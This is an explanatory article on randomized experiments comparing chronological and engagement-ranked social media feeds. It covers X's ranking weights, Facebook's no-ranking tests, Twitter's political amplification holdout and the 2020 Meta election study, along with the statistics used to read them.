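# Chronological and algorithmic feeds: what randomized experiments show about engagement ranking and neutral baselines

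## How feeds are ordered and how experiments compare them

A social media feed is the list of posts a platform shows users when they open the app. On early platforms, it held posts from the accounts the user followed, with the newest at the top. Most large platforms now offer an algorithmic feed instead, in which software picks and orders the posts separately for each user and usually adds some from accounts the user does not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, date the change at Twitter, now X, to 2016.

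Every ranking system of this kind has an objective, the quantity its builders want to maximize. On social media this objective has mostly been engagement, which includes clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent looking. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) use "engagement-based ranking" for systems that personalize a feed by predicting what each user will engage with. Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and watching an embedded video.

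Critics suspect that this way of ordering posts spreads anger and falsehoods and makes people's politics more hostile. Many of them, and some lawmakers, regard the old newest-first feed as the neutral alternative. Researchers can test part of that suspicion by giving some users one feed and other users another, but the conclusions they can draw depend on exactly how the two feeds differ.

### How a ranked feed picks its posts

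X is a well-documented example because the company has published much of its code, first in March 2023 and several times since. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed the 2023 version. When a user opened For You, X's algorithmic feed, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts. Roughly half came from accounts the user followed, and the rest came from accounts the user didn't follow, which the system found through shared interests and interactions. A quick, crude model narrowed the pool. A larger neural network then used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post to estimate how likely the user was to like, reply to, retweet or otherwise interact with each remaining post. The system combined those probabilities into one score per post and sorted the posts by score.

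*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced a single post through the filters and score reductions in the code that X released in 2025. The post had to be less than 48 hours old and new to the viewer before the code would score it. The code then multiplied the score by 0.75 if the viewer did not follow the account, and by 0.75 again if the post was a reply, so a reply from an unfollowed account kept about 56% of its original score. These multipliers are the defaults in the published code, and X can override them. Four more filters, if X had switched them on, removed posts that its language model Grok had labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence. Finally, the code inserted advertisements and account suggestions at fixed positions among the ranked posts.

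The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the company's judgment of how much each kind of reaction is worth. Li and Gao point out that a platform can change the weights without retraining its models. In 2023 Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5, though X has since replaced these weights. Suppose a user follows two people, one of whom has just posted a joke and the other a provocative opinion about parking. The example below uses the 2023 weights and invented probabilities.

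| Action | Weight in 2023 | Joke: probability | Joke: weight × probability | Parking: probability | Parking: weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 4% | 0.040 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 5% | 0.675 |
| Score | | | 0.275 | | 0.705 |

The user is five times as likely to like the joke, but the parking opinion ranks first because of the reply term. With a reply weight of 5.0 and the other two weights unchanged, the joke would score 0.19 and the parking opinion 0.28. Below a reply weight of 2.75, the joke would rank first. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the order even when the user, posts and forecasts stay the same.

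Negative reactions enter the sum in the same way. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the old weight of a report as roughly −369. If the model estimated a 2 in 1,000 chance that this user would report the parking opinion, the post's score would fall by 0.738, to slightly below zero.

X has since rebuilt the system. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the version that X published in January 2026 uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which the company adapted from its Grok-1 model. The final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements, as described in xAI's *X algorithm*, the guide that accompanies the code. The model now makes about sixty predictions per post. In the August 2026 release, a like counted 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. By early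 December, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, based on Mick's reading of the newest code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

An experiment from 2023 therefore tested a formula that is no longer used. Outsiders often cannot tell what the formula was at a given time. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in X's 2025 release, all set to zero because X keeps the working values outside the published code.

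As JOPR explains, the ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, and it has no term for likes or reports that a post has already received. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the order at all. Many people misread the weights after the August release, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. A score is also a poor guide to reach. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* against reading that as two to four times the audience. Reach depends on how users respond to a post and how the system responds to them, so the gain could have been smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold.

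### What a switch to newest-first changes

A chronological feed needs no forecasts or weights. The usual version, which Milli and colleagues call the reverse-chronological baseline, shows the most recent posts from the accounts a user follows. A baseline is the feed against which researchers measure another feed's effects, and in this field it has most often been the chronological feed.

Moving a user from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one changes the order of the posts and the filters and demotions applied to them. It usually also changes the pool of posts, by removing those from accounts the user does not follow. Gauthier and colleagues collected feeds on X in 2023 and confirmed that the algorithmic feed added posts from such accounts, moved some posts up and hid others.

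The demotions can have a large effect when one account posts often. If a viewer follows someone who posts eight times in a morning, X's current For You feed gives the first post its full score, the second 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, according to JOPR. A plain newest-first feed shows all eight without demotion, and they appear consecutively if no other account the viewer follows posts in between. The filters also depend on the pool a post comes from. JOPR counts 26 checks that X applies only when the viewer does not follow the author.

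If people on the chronological feed see fewer angry posts, the engagement score may have been moving angry posts to the top of the algorithmic feed. Or the angry posts may have come mostly from accounts they don't follow, in which case a feed of followed accounts would have been calmer in any order. Researchers can't separate these explanations just by comparing the two feeds. They would have to keep the pool of posts and the filters the same and change only the order.

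X has since built something close to that arrangement. In late 2025 it began ranking posts from followed accounts in the Following tab by predicted engagement as well, and Social Media Today reported that strict chronological order had become an option users must choose. PiunikaWeb's *X Following feed not in chronological order* (2026) found in February that the option had become harder to reach in the mobile app, while the web version still let users pick between "Popular" and "Recent". Because "Following" and "chronological" meant the same thing on X in 2023 but no longer do, a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

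### Random assignment and the size of an effect

Comparing people who already use the algorithmic feed with people who already use the chronological one doesn't isolate the feed's effect, because the second group chose to change a setting that most people leave alone. Among the participants that Gauthier and colleagues recruited, 76% were on the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. The other 24% probably differed from them in many ways before any feed influenced them.

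Random assignment removes this problem. Because chance decides who gets which feed, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured. The control group gets the feed that other feeds are compared with. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the feed is the cause. The groups can stop being alike, however, if many more people drop out of one than another. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to change their setting left before the end, compared with 20.9% of those who could keep theirs. This gap is small, and the researchers checked that it did not drive their results.

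Some participants also don't use the feed they were assigned. Researchers usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people kept to their assignment. Dropping those who didn't would bring back selection bias, because people who stick with an unfamiliar feed for weeks are not a random sample. However, the intention-to-treat effect is smaller than the effect on those who comply. If 85% of each group use their assigned feed and the other 15% use the opposite one, 85% of the algorithmic group and 15% of the chronological group use the algorithmic feed. The difference is only 70 percentage points, so a true effect of 0.10 is measured as 0.07. Self-reported compliance in the X experiment was about 85%.

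The unit in that example is the standard deviation (s.d.), which measures how widely people vary on an outcome. Researchers use it to put minutes of use and survey answers on one scale. An effect of 0.1 s.d. is small for any one person. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of that size moves someone from the middle to about the 54th percentile. It might still matter across millions of users, but deciding whether it does takes judgment as well as statistics.

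Many of the political results concern affective polarization, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The studies measure it with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. If these ratings had a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be a change of 2.5 degrees. The gap can also stay the same when feelings change. A feed that made this person five degrees colder towards both parties would leave it at 60.

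### What a null result leaves possible

Any estimate from a sample is uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval shows by how much. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the result is called "not statistically significant", or null for short.

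A null result doesn't establish that there was no effect, though newspapers tend to report it that way. Among people in the X experiment who had started on the algorithmic feed, assignment to the chronological one lowered a combined measure of engagement by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.01. This is a null result because the interval includes zero. But a fall of 0.12 is as far from the estimate as zero is, so the data fit a fall of that size about as well as they fit no change. The result does make a fall much larger than 0.12 unlikely.

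The size of the effects that a null result can rule out depends mainly on the number of participants. For two groups of n people each and an outcome measured in standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(2/n) on either side of the estimate. The groups in this comparison had roughly 1,900 people each, which gives 0.06 and matches the published interval. With a quarter as many people, the interval would be twice as wide. Narrowing it to 0.02 on either side would require about 19,000 people per group, which is one reason experiments with a platform's cooperation are attractive.

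The opposite error is to read too much into a statistically significant result. An experiment that measures twenty unrelated outcomes, none of which the feed affects, will produce, on average, one significant result by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Gauthier and colleagues guarded against this by registering their design in advance and combining all their questions about policy and current events into a single index.

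### A difference between two feeds

Even with these precautions, an experiment still measures a difference between feeds, so the amount of amplification researchers find depends on the baseline feed they choose. Amplification is how much more of some kind of post people see in one feed than in the baseline. If 15% of the posts in an algorithmic feed are political, compared with 10% in a chronological feed, the algorithm increases the share of political posts by half. Compared with a feed of generally popular posts, of which perhaps 20% are political, the same algorithm reduces that share by a quarter.

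A feed's measured effect on people also depends on the feed it is compared with. For example, after two months the average thermometer gap might be 52 degrees among users of the algorithmic feed, 50 among users of the chronological feed and 55 among users of a feed of random posts. A research team that compared the algorithmic feed with the chronological one would report that the algorithm increases polarization, while a team that compared it with random posts would report that the algorithm reduces it. Both would have measured correctly. But the first team wouldn't know whether the algorithmic feed had pushed people apart or the chronological feed had brought them together, because its experiment measured only the difference between the two.

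## Facebook's and Twitter's own tests of unranked feeds

Platforms could compare feeds long before outside researchers could, because a company can change the feeds of randomly chosen accounts without recruiting anyone. Facebook and Twitter both did this in the 2010s. Facebook's results became public only through a leak, while Twitter published an analysis of its own test in 2021. Both companies have changed their ranking since then, so the numbers below come from feeds that no longer exist.

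### Facebook with ranking switched off

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher turned off almost all ranking in News Feed, the platform's main feed, for 0.05% of users. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz made the test public in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021), drawing on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had disclosed to US regulators and Congress. Facebook then had more than two billion monthly users, so the test covered roughly a million people, enough that chance explains very little of the results. However, the researcher wrote up the results while the test was still running, and Kantrowitz does not say how long it lasted.

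| Outcome | Change without ranking |
|---|---|
| Posts that users hid | Up 50% |
| Back-and-forth comments between friends | Down 20% |
| Posts seen from public pages the user did not follow | Doubled |
| Posts seen from Facebook Groups | Up (no figure) |
| Time spent scrolling through News Feed | Up (no figure) |
| Advertisements seen and revenue from them | Up (no figure) |
| Number of sessions | Falling (no figure) |

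Revenue unexpectedly rose because people scrolled further to find something interesting and passed more advertisements along the way. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) took this as evidence against the idea that Facebook ranks posts purely for profit, but conceded that annoyed users might eventually leave, which would reduce revenue. The falling number of sessions suggests that this could happen. For example, someone who opens Facebook ten times a day for three minutes spends 30 minutes there. If each visit grows to three and a half minutes, the daily total rises to 31.5 minutes with nine visits but falls to 28 with eight. A short test can therefore find gains in time and revenue that would turn into losses over a longer period.

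Other Facebook documents report that engagement fell without ranking. ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021) summarizes a Washington Post report on at least two tests in which users got a chronological list of their friends' posts. An internal report from 2014, titled "Feed ranking is good", found that users without ranking spent less time in News Feed, posted less, interacted less and logged in less often. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee wrote that usage and engagement drop immediately wherever Facebook disables ranking. An immediate drop is hard to reconcile with the extra scrolling in the February test, unless the employee was counting visits or clicks instead of minutes. On balance, the documents suggest that ranking made people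 use Facebook more, but none of the published accounts says how much more.

The 20% fall in comments between friends and the 50% rise in hidden posts are also weaker evidence about user satisfaction than they seem. In January 2018 Facebook had announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", which it measured largely by comments between friends. Those comments should fall when the ranking is removed. The fall shows that the ranking worked as designed, but not that users missed the conversations, some of which were quarrels. The rise in hidden posts is a count, and people were scrolling past more posts. If they saw 50% more posts and hid the same fraction as before, they would hide 50% more. Kantrowitz reads the rise as a sign of displeasure, which is plausible, but he has no figure for hides per post seen.

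Kantrowitz reports that measures of bad content "shot through the roof" when the ranking was switched off. This happened even though the researcher had left on the "integrity pass", the first layer of the algorithm, which sorts posts for problems such as misinformation and spam before engagement is considered. The doubling of posts from unfollowed public pages may be part of the reason. These posts often entered the feed because a friend had commented on them, and Facebook normally cut their distribution heavily because users complained about their quality. Switching off the ranking removed that demotion. The test therefore compared Facebook's algorithm with a feed that, unlike the usual chronological one, still held many strangers' posts.

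Even the friends' posts came from networks that users had built under a ranked feed. The employee behind the May 2018 presentation, titled "Is Ranking Good?", argued that ranking makes a "bad" friendship almost harmless, since two people with nothing in common will rarely see each other's posts. Users can then accept hundreds of friend requests without getting a boring feed. Cameron and colleagues note that other employees disagreed in the comments. But if the argument is right, it counts against every short test of this kind, because someone who has spent years adding friends under a ranked feed suddenly sees all of their posts and has had no time to unfollow anybody. A fairer test of the chronological feed would use people who had used one for years.

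### Twitter's chronological holdout

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old newest-first timeline as a holdout, a control group that never gets the new product. It did this for commercial reasons, to have a baseline for monitoring and improving its algorithm. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline. Twitter also randomly assigned new accounts to the two groups as they joined. The Conversation puts the control group at 11,617,373 accounts and the treatment group at 46,470,596. Many of those accounts were dormant or automated, and nearly two million accounts in the control group were active on a given day.

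Control users saw tweets and retweets from the accounts they followed, along with advertisements. The ranked timeline also included some tweets from outside the user's network, such as tweets that a followed account had liked but not retweeted. Treatment users could switch to newest-first on their phones, but the setting reverted after a period of inactivity. The researchers still counted people who switched as treated, so the comparison is intention-to-treat.

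Huszár and colleagues measured reach, meaning the number of different users who saw at least one tweet from a given set on a given day. A user "saw" a tweet if at least half of it was on the screen for half a second. They then defined amplification as follows:

amplification = ((treatment users reached + 1) / (4 × control users reached + 4) − 1) × 100%

The 4 adjusts for the treatment group being four times as large as the control group. If 99 control users and 599 treatment users see a senator's tweet on Monday, the fraction is 600/400 and the amplification is 50%, meaning that an account with the ranked timeline was one and a half times as likely to encounter the senator. A score of 0% means the senator reached equal shares of both groups, and 100% means the share was twice as large in the treatment group. The added constants prevent division by zero. They have little effect on scores for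 large audiences but lower those for small ones. With 10 control users and 40 treatment users, the shares are equal, but the formula gives −7%.

### The parties and their politicians

The researchers applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. They counted only views from the legislator's own country. Every party had a positive score, and some exceeded 200%, which means ranking more than tripled the party's reach. They then compared the main left-wing and right-wing parties in each country.

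| Country | Left | Right | Higher amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals, 43% | Conservatives, 167% | Right |
| United Kingdom | Labour, 112% | Conservatives, 176% | Right |
| United States | Democrats | Republicans | Right |
| Japan | Constitutional Democrats | Liberal Democrats | Right |
| France | Socialists | Republicans | Right |
| Spain | Socialists | People's Party | Right |
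| Germany | Social Democrats | CDU/CSU | No significant difference |

Fame and office do not explain the pattern. In Canada and the United Kingdom, the result stayed much the same after the researchers excluded party leaders and senior ministers, and governing parties had no consistent advantage over the opposition. Far-left and far-right parties, such as Die Linke in Germany and Vox in Spain, generally had lower amplification than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to the common assumption that the algorithm favoured the extremes.

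The study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured parties of the right, as newspapers reported, but it did not find the same pattern for individual politicians. When Huszár and colleagues scored each legislator separately in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, the scores varied widely within every party. Compared with the chronological timeline, ranking increased some politicians' reach by up to 400% and reduced that of others. Party membership had no statistically significant association with a politician's score.

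Both findings can be true because reach counts people, and a person who sees two colleagues from the same party counts once for the party. Take two parties with two politicians each, and scale the treatment group down to the size of the control group. On the chronological timeline every politician reaches 100 people, and on the ranked one every politician reaches 200, so all four have an amplification of 100%. Suppose also that ranking gives the two colleagues in each party 100 viewers in common, so that each party reaches 300 people in all. The parties differ only in who follows them:

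| | Chronological reach of the party | Ranked reach of the party | Group amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A: the same 100 people follow both politicians | 100 | 300 | 200% |
| Party B: a different 100 people follow each politician | 200 | 300 | 50% |

The algorithm has treated all four politicians alike, yet Party A gets four times the amplification of Party B. This effect may partly explain the difference between Canada's Liberals and Conservatives. Very active politicians also weigh heavily in a party's total, so the researchers resampled each party's membership to keep single accounts from driving the result. The group score is better for judging whether a party's message reaches more of the public, while the individual score is better for judging whether the algorithm disadvantages politicians for belonging to the left. The study found no evidence of such a disadvantage, but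 individual scores varied so much that it could easily have missed a modest one.

The effects were much smaller for American news. The researchers collected about 100 million tweets with links to articles and sorted them by the outlet's political leaning, using labels from two companies that rate media bias. The size of the right's advantage depended on which labels they used. With AllSides' labels, strongly partisan outlets gained more from ranking than centrist ones, and the partisan right gained marginally more than the partisan left, which gained 12%. With Ad Fontes' labels, the partisan left gained 10.5%, noticeably less than most other categories.

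### Four years on different timelines

The holdout ran long enough to avoid the problem with Facebook's short tests, but its length creates other problems. By 2020 the older accounts in the control group had spent four years on a chronological timeline, while still getting personalized search results, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow. They may have come to follow different accounts than people on the ranked timeline did. Someone whose chronological timeline shows all fifteen of a politician's daily tweets might unfollow the politician, while someone on the ranked timeline sees the best two and keeps following. Such unfollowing would add to the politician's measured amplification. The effect could also go the other way if control users followed more politicians because nothing else showed them popular political tweets. The study compares what people saw and doesn't separate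 the effect of ranking from the effect of changes in whom people follow.

The amplification figures also depend on how often people opened Twitter, because the formula divides by all the accounts in each group, active or not. Milli and colleagues cite randomized experiments at Twitter in which ranking increased the time users spent on the platform, which agrees with most of Facebook's documents. If 10% fewer control accounts were active on a given day, everything on Twitter would show an amplification of about 11%, even if ranking had no effect on which tweets active users saw. That is roughly the size of the figures for news, but far too small to account for the Canadian Conservatives' 167%. It would also affect left and right about equally, so the comparisons between parties are more reliable than the individual amplification figures.

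Huszár and colleagues stress that ranking affected even the control group, because its members saw what people with ranked timelines chose to retweet. The researchers expect this mixing to shrink the differences between the groups, so that their figures understate the effect of ranking. That seems likely for the mixing alone, but the total error could go in either direction once the drift in follows is included. Twitter also used the gap between the two groups to improve the ranked timeline, so the ranking changed during the experiment.

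Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, and several departments had to approve the paper, though none asked for changes. The team had also privately registered hypotheses about abusive tweets and misinformation, but put politics first in 2020 because the outside data on politicians were better. The published results therefore don't cover abuse or misinformation, which critics of engagement ranking worry about most.

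They also don't explain the right's advantage, and Twitter invited outside researchers to look for a cause when it announced the study. Later work partly supports the finding. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed in 2023 promoted conservative content compared with the chronological one. But *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that amplification depended on the viewer. The algorithm made far-left accounts about 22% more visible (interval 5% to 43%) to the 51 far-left participants who followed them. The estimate for right-leaning accounts was an 11% reduction, with an interval that included zero. The sample is much smaller than Twitter's, but the results suggest that a national average can combine opposite effects on different people.

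Neither company published results on how the feeds affected users' opinions. If a politician's posts reach twice as many people, they may persuade those people, annoy them or go unnoticed, and a count of half-second views can't distinguish these outcomes. To measure effects on opinion, researchers had to survey users as well as change their feeds. Outside academics first did so on a large scale with Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the 2020 US election. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that three months on a chronological feed did not significantly change polarization or political knowledge.

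## The 2020 Meta experiment with chronological feeds

In autumn 2020 Meta moved thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds while academics surveyed their political opinions. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the results in the journal *Science* under the title *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* These users spent less time on both platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes stayed very close to those of users who kept the algorithmic feed. In 2024 other researchers pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment, so the algorithmic feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the one Facebook normally ran.

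The experiment was part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues, who worked with Meta's researchers. According to CSMaP, Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and it could not censor findings. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a parallel experiment, reports that the academics took no pay and registered their analysis plan before the data were available.

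### Recruitment and design

In August and September 2020, Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), adult users in the United States were asked to complete five surveys, share their activity on the platform and let the researchers track their other internet use. The first survey took about ten minutes and was unpaid. The 2020 Election Research Project's *Survey Questionnaires* (2023) gives its sample as 309,243 consenting users.

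About 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation to take part, and roughly 194,000 of them, or 1.3%, consented. The chronological-feed experiment drew on this pool and had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Participants were randomly assigned either to get the chronological feed or to keep the algorithmic one. Meta changed the feeds itself, so participants didn't have to change a setting and leave it that way, as they did in the later X experiment.

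Only one person in 75 agreed to take part, so the participants probably didn't resemble Facebook's users as a whole. Guess and colleagues weighted them by predicted ideology, number of friends, number of political pages followed, days active and other traits. For example, if people who rarely open Facebook make up 20% of its users but only 10% of the participants, each of those participants gets a weight of 2. The weighted result estimates the effect on US users in general, but the weights can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as the patience to fill in five surveys.

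The chronological feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December, with the presidential election on 3 November roughly in the middle. Nyhan and colleagues give the dates of the five surveys:

| Survey | Dates in 2020 | Days since the feeds changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 August to 12 September | Before the change |
| 2 | 8 to 23 September | Before the change |
| 3 | 9 to 23 October | 15 to 29 |
| 4 | 4 to 18 November | 41 to 55 |
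| 5 | 9 to 23 December | 76 to 90 |

The researchers registered predictions that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarization and issue polarization, which is how divided people are over policies such as immigration or Covid-19 restrictions. But they also expected users to know less about the campaign and recent news, and to participate less in politics, both on and off the platform.

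On Facebook, this comparison is cleaner than the one on X, where the chronological feed also removed posts from accounts the user didn't follow. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) reports that, apart from advertisements, Facebook's feed in 2020 contained only posts from a user's friends and from the people, Pages and Groups the user had chosen to follow. Both groups therefore had the same kind of pool of posts, and the experiment changed the order and the demotions. It still can't separate the effect of predicting engagement from the effect of demoting sources that Facebook distrusted, because newest-first order removes both.

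### Time on the platforms

Facebook's leaked documents suggested that ranking made people use the platform more, but they didn't include a figure for how much. CSMaP reports that in the 2020 experiment, participants on Facebook's algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day on the platform than the average US monthly active user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more. If the average user spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook, the two groups spent 51.9 and 41.1 minutes. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time on Facebook than the algorithmic group. On Instagram, the difference was about 11%.

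Much larger numbers circulated after publication. Some reports said that time on the platform fell by half, apparently because 37 is about half of 73, and Iyer's primer says the chronological group spent 73% less time than the control group. Both claims are wrong because they treat percentages above the national average as total amounts of time. People who are 73% and 37% above average differ by much less than these claims suggest, because both percentages are added to the average user's 30 minutes.

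A fall of a fifth is still large for a change that removed no features and blocked no accounts. Likes, comments and reshares also fell. But the one-fifth figure is an average for the participants, who used Facebook much more than most users do. People who open Facebook once a week may react less strongly, or may stop opening it.

Users spent part of that time on other apps. Iyer reports that use of TikTok rose by 36%, or 2.19 hours over the study, and use of YouTube by 20%, or 5.63 hours. Over 91 days, that is about a minute and a half more of TikTok and almost four minutes more of YouTube each day. These figures can only cover people who let the researchers track their other internet use. In Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers*, Tucker said that people on Facebook's chronological feed also used Instagram more.

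TikTok and YouTube also rank by predicted engagement, so some participants replaced one algorithmic feed with another. The political results therefore reflect the effect of a chronological feed on one platform while the others stayed the same. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if every platform switched and people had no ranked feed to move to.

### The mix of posts

Guess and colleagues used Meta's internal systems to classify the posts that participants saw. CSMaP gives the average share of each kind of post and the change under the chronological feed. The last column below is the product of the two.

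| Platform and kind of post | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, political | 13.5% | Up 15.2% | 15.6% |
| Facebook, from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | Up 68.8% | 4.4% |
| Facebook, uncivil | 3.2% | Down 43% | 1.8% |
| Instagram, political | 5.3% | Up 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Instagram, from untrustworthy sources | 1.3% | Up 22.1% | 1.6% |
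| Instagram, uncivil | 1.6% | No decrease | |

With a chronological feed, someone who sees 200 Facebook posts a day would see about nine posts from untrustworthy sources instead of about five, and fewer than four uncivil posts instead of about six. Critics of engagement ranking expected the fall in incivility, but few expected the neutral alternative to show two-thirds more material from sources with a record of spreading falsehoods.

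These figures are shares of the feed, though, and the chronological group spent less time scrolling. If the number of posts people saw fell in proportion to their time, they would have seen about 9% fewer political posts in total, even though the political share rose (1.152 × 0.792 ≈ 0.91). The number of posts from untrustworthy sources would have risen by about 34%, compared with 69% for their share. The true counts may be higher, because people can scroll faster past posts that bore them. The count is arguably more relevant than the share to whether a feed changes anyone's mind.

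Content from untrustworthy sources increased in the chronological feed because removing Meta's ranking also removed a penalty on many of those sources. Under a policy against repeat offenders, Facebook had reduced the visibility of Pages that fact-checkers had flagged twice in 90 days, and of Groups they had flagged three times. González-Bailón and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources in nearly the same way, as Pages and Groups with at least two posts that fact-checkers had rated false since 2018, and websites with at least two such links.

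For the same reason, the 68.8% increase does not show that misinformation rose. Between July 2020 and February 2021, fact-checkers rated false about 114,000 posts that had at least 100 reshares. Ordinary users, to whom the label "untrustworthy" did not apply, started 89% of them. Only about 16,000 of the posts carried the label. The measure therefore missed most false posts, which could have become more or less common in the chronological feed.

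The drop in uncivil posts on Facebook fits the suspicion that engagement ranking rewards insults because people respond to them. The evidence would be stronger if Instagram had shown the same drop, but removing its algorithm, which also favoured posts that held people's attention, did not reduce incivility. Instagram had half as much incivility to begin with, and perhaps pictures leave less room for arguments. Even so, Facebook's result can't be a general property of ranking by engagement.

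The chronological feed also changed the political mix of sources. On Facebook, posts from sources that shared the user's politics fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and posts from the opposite side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. The share from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences rose. The algorithm had therefore been showing people more posts from both sides than a chronological feed did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only surrounds users with people who agree with them.

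In 2018, a Facebook employee objected that people had chosen their friend lists while ranking was hiding most of the posts. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election* makes much the same objection about Groups and Pages. The experiment still tests what would happen if Facebook switched its existing users to a chronological feed tomorrow, but the objection is a reason not to treat the results as a description of chronological feeds in general.

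### Political attitudes and knowledge

The surveys detected no effect on polarization. The table gives the weighted estimates in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number means the outcome was higher with the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) |
| Issue polarization | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) |
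| News knowledge | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.03) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.06) |
| Political engagement on the platform | −0.12 (−0.13 to −0.11) | About −0.10 (−0.11 to −0.09) |

The confidence intervals for polarization are narrow. If the gap on the feeling thermometer has a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is three-quarters of a degree. A few months of chronological order is therefore unlikely to make Americans feel even one degree warmer toward the other party on average.

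Participants also did not differ in trust in the media and political institutions, or in their belief that the election was legitimate. Kelly reports in *Chronological feeds won't fix platform polarization, new Meta-backed research suggests* that the feed did not change how many people said they signed petitions, attended rallies or voted. Political activity on both platforms did fall, as the researchers had predicted. People who use Facebook less have fewer chances to like a candidate's post there.

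For news knowledge on Facebook, the weighted estimate is close to zero, but the unweighted estimate, which describes only the participants, shows that knowledge was 0.035 standard deviations lower with the chronological feed (interval −0.061 to −0.008). The researchers had predicted a loss of this kind, but with so many outcomes it could also be chance, and the difference is tiny either way.

Small effects were likely even if the critics are right about ranking. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, a former Facebook and Twitter economist, compares the limit of 0.03 standard deviations with the growth of affective polarization in the United States, which he puts at 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. That averages about 0.007 standard deviations every three months. Even if Facebook's algorithm had caused all of that growth, and switching it off for a user immediately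 stopped that user from becoming more polarized, the two groups would differ by 0.007 after three months, too small a difference to distinguish from zero in an experiment with a margin of 0.03.

Cunningham thinks social media probably accounts for less than half of the growth in polarization, because polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed and other countries have not had a similar rise. He argues that the experiment can rule out a quick change from switching feeds but has little bearing on a slow change from years of use. He also counts the exposure as a month and a half, not three months, presumably because some of the surveys came well before the end.

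The overall result could also hide effects that cancelled out. The chronological feed contained fewer insults, which might calm people, and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which might stir them up. If these changes moved affective polarization by −0.03 and +0.03, the survey would show zero net effect, just as it would if neither change had any effect. Separating these cases would require an experiment that changed one kind of post at a time.

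Guess and colleagues suggest other reasons for the null result. Three months may have been too short, and the United States may not be typical. The friends of people on the chronological feed also still had algorithmic feeds, which influenced what those friends read and shared. Gauthier and colleagues later suggested that years on an algorithmic feed have effects that switching it off does not undo. Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same.

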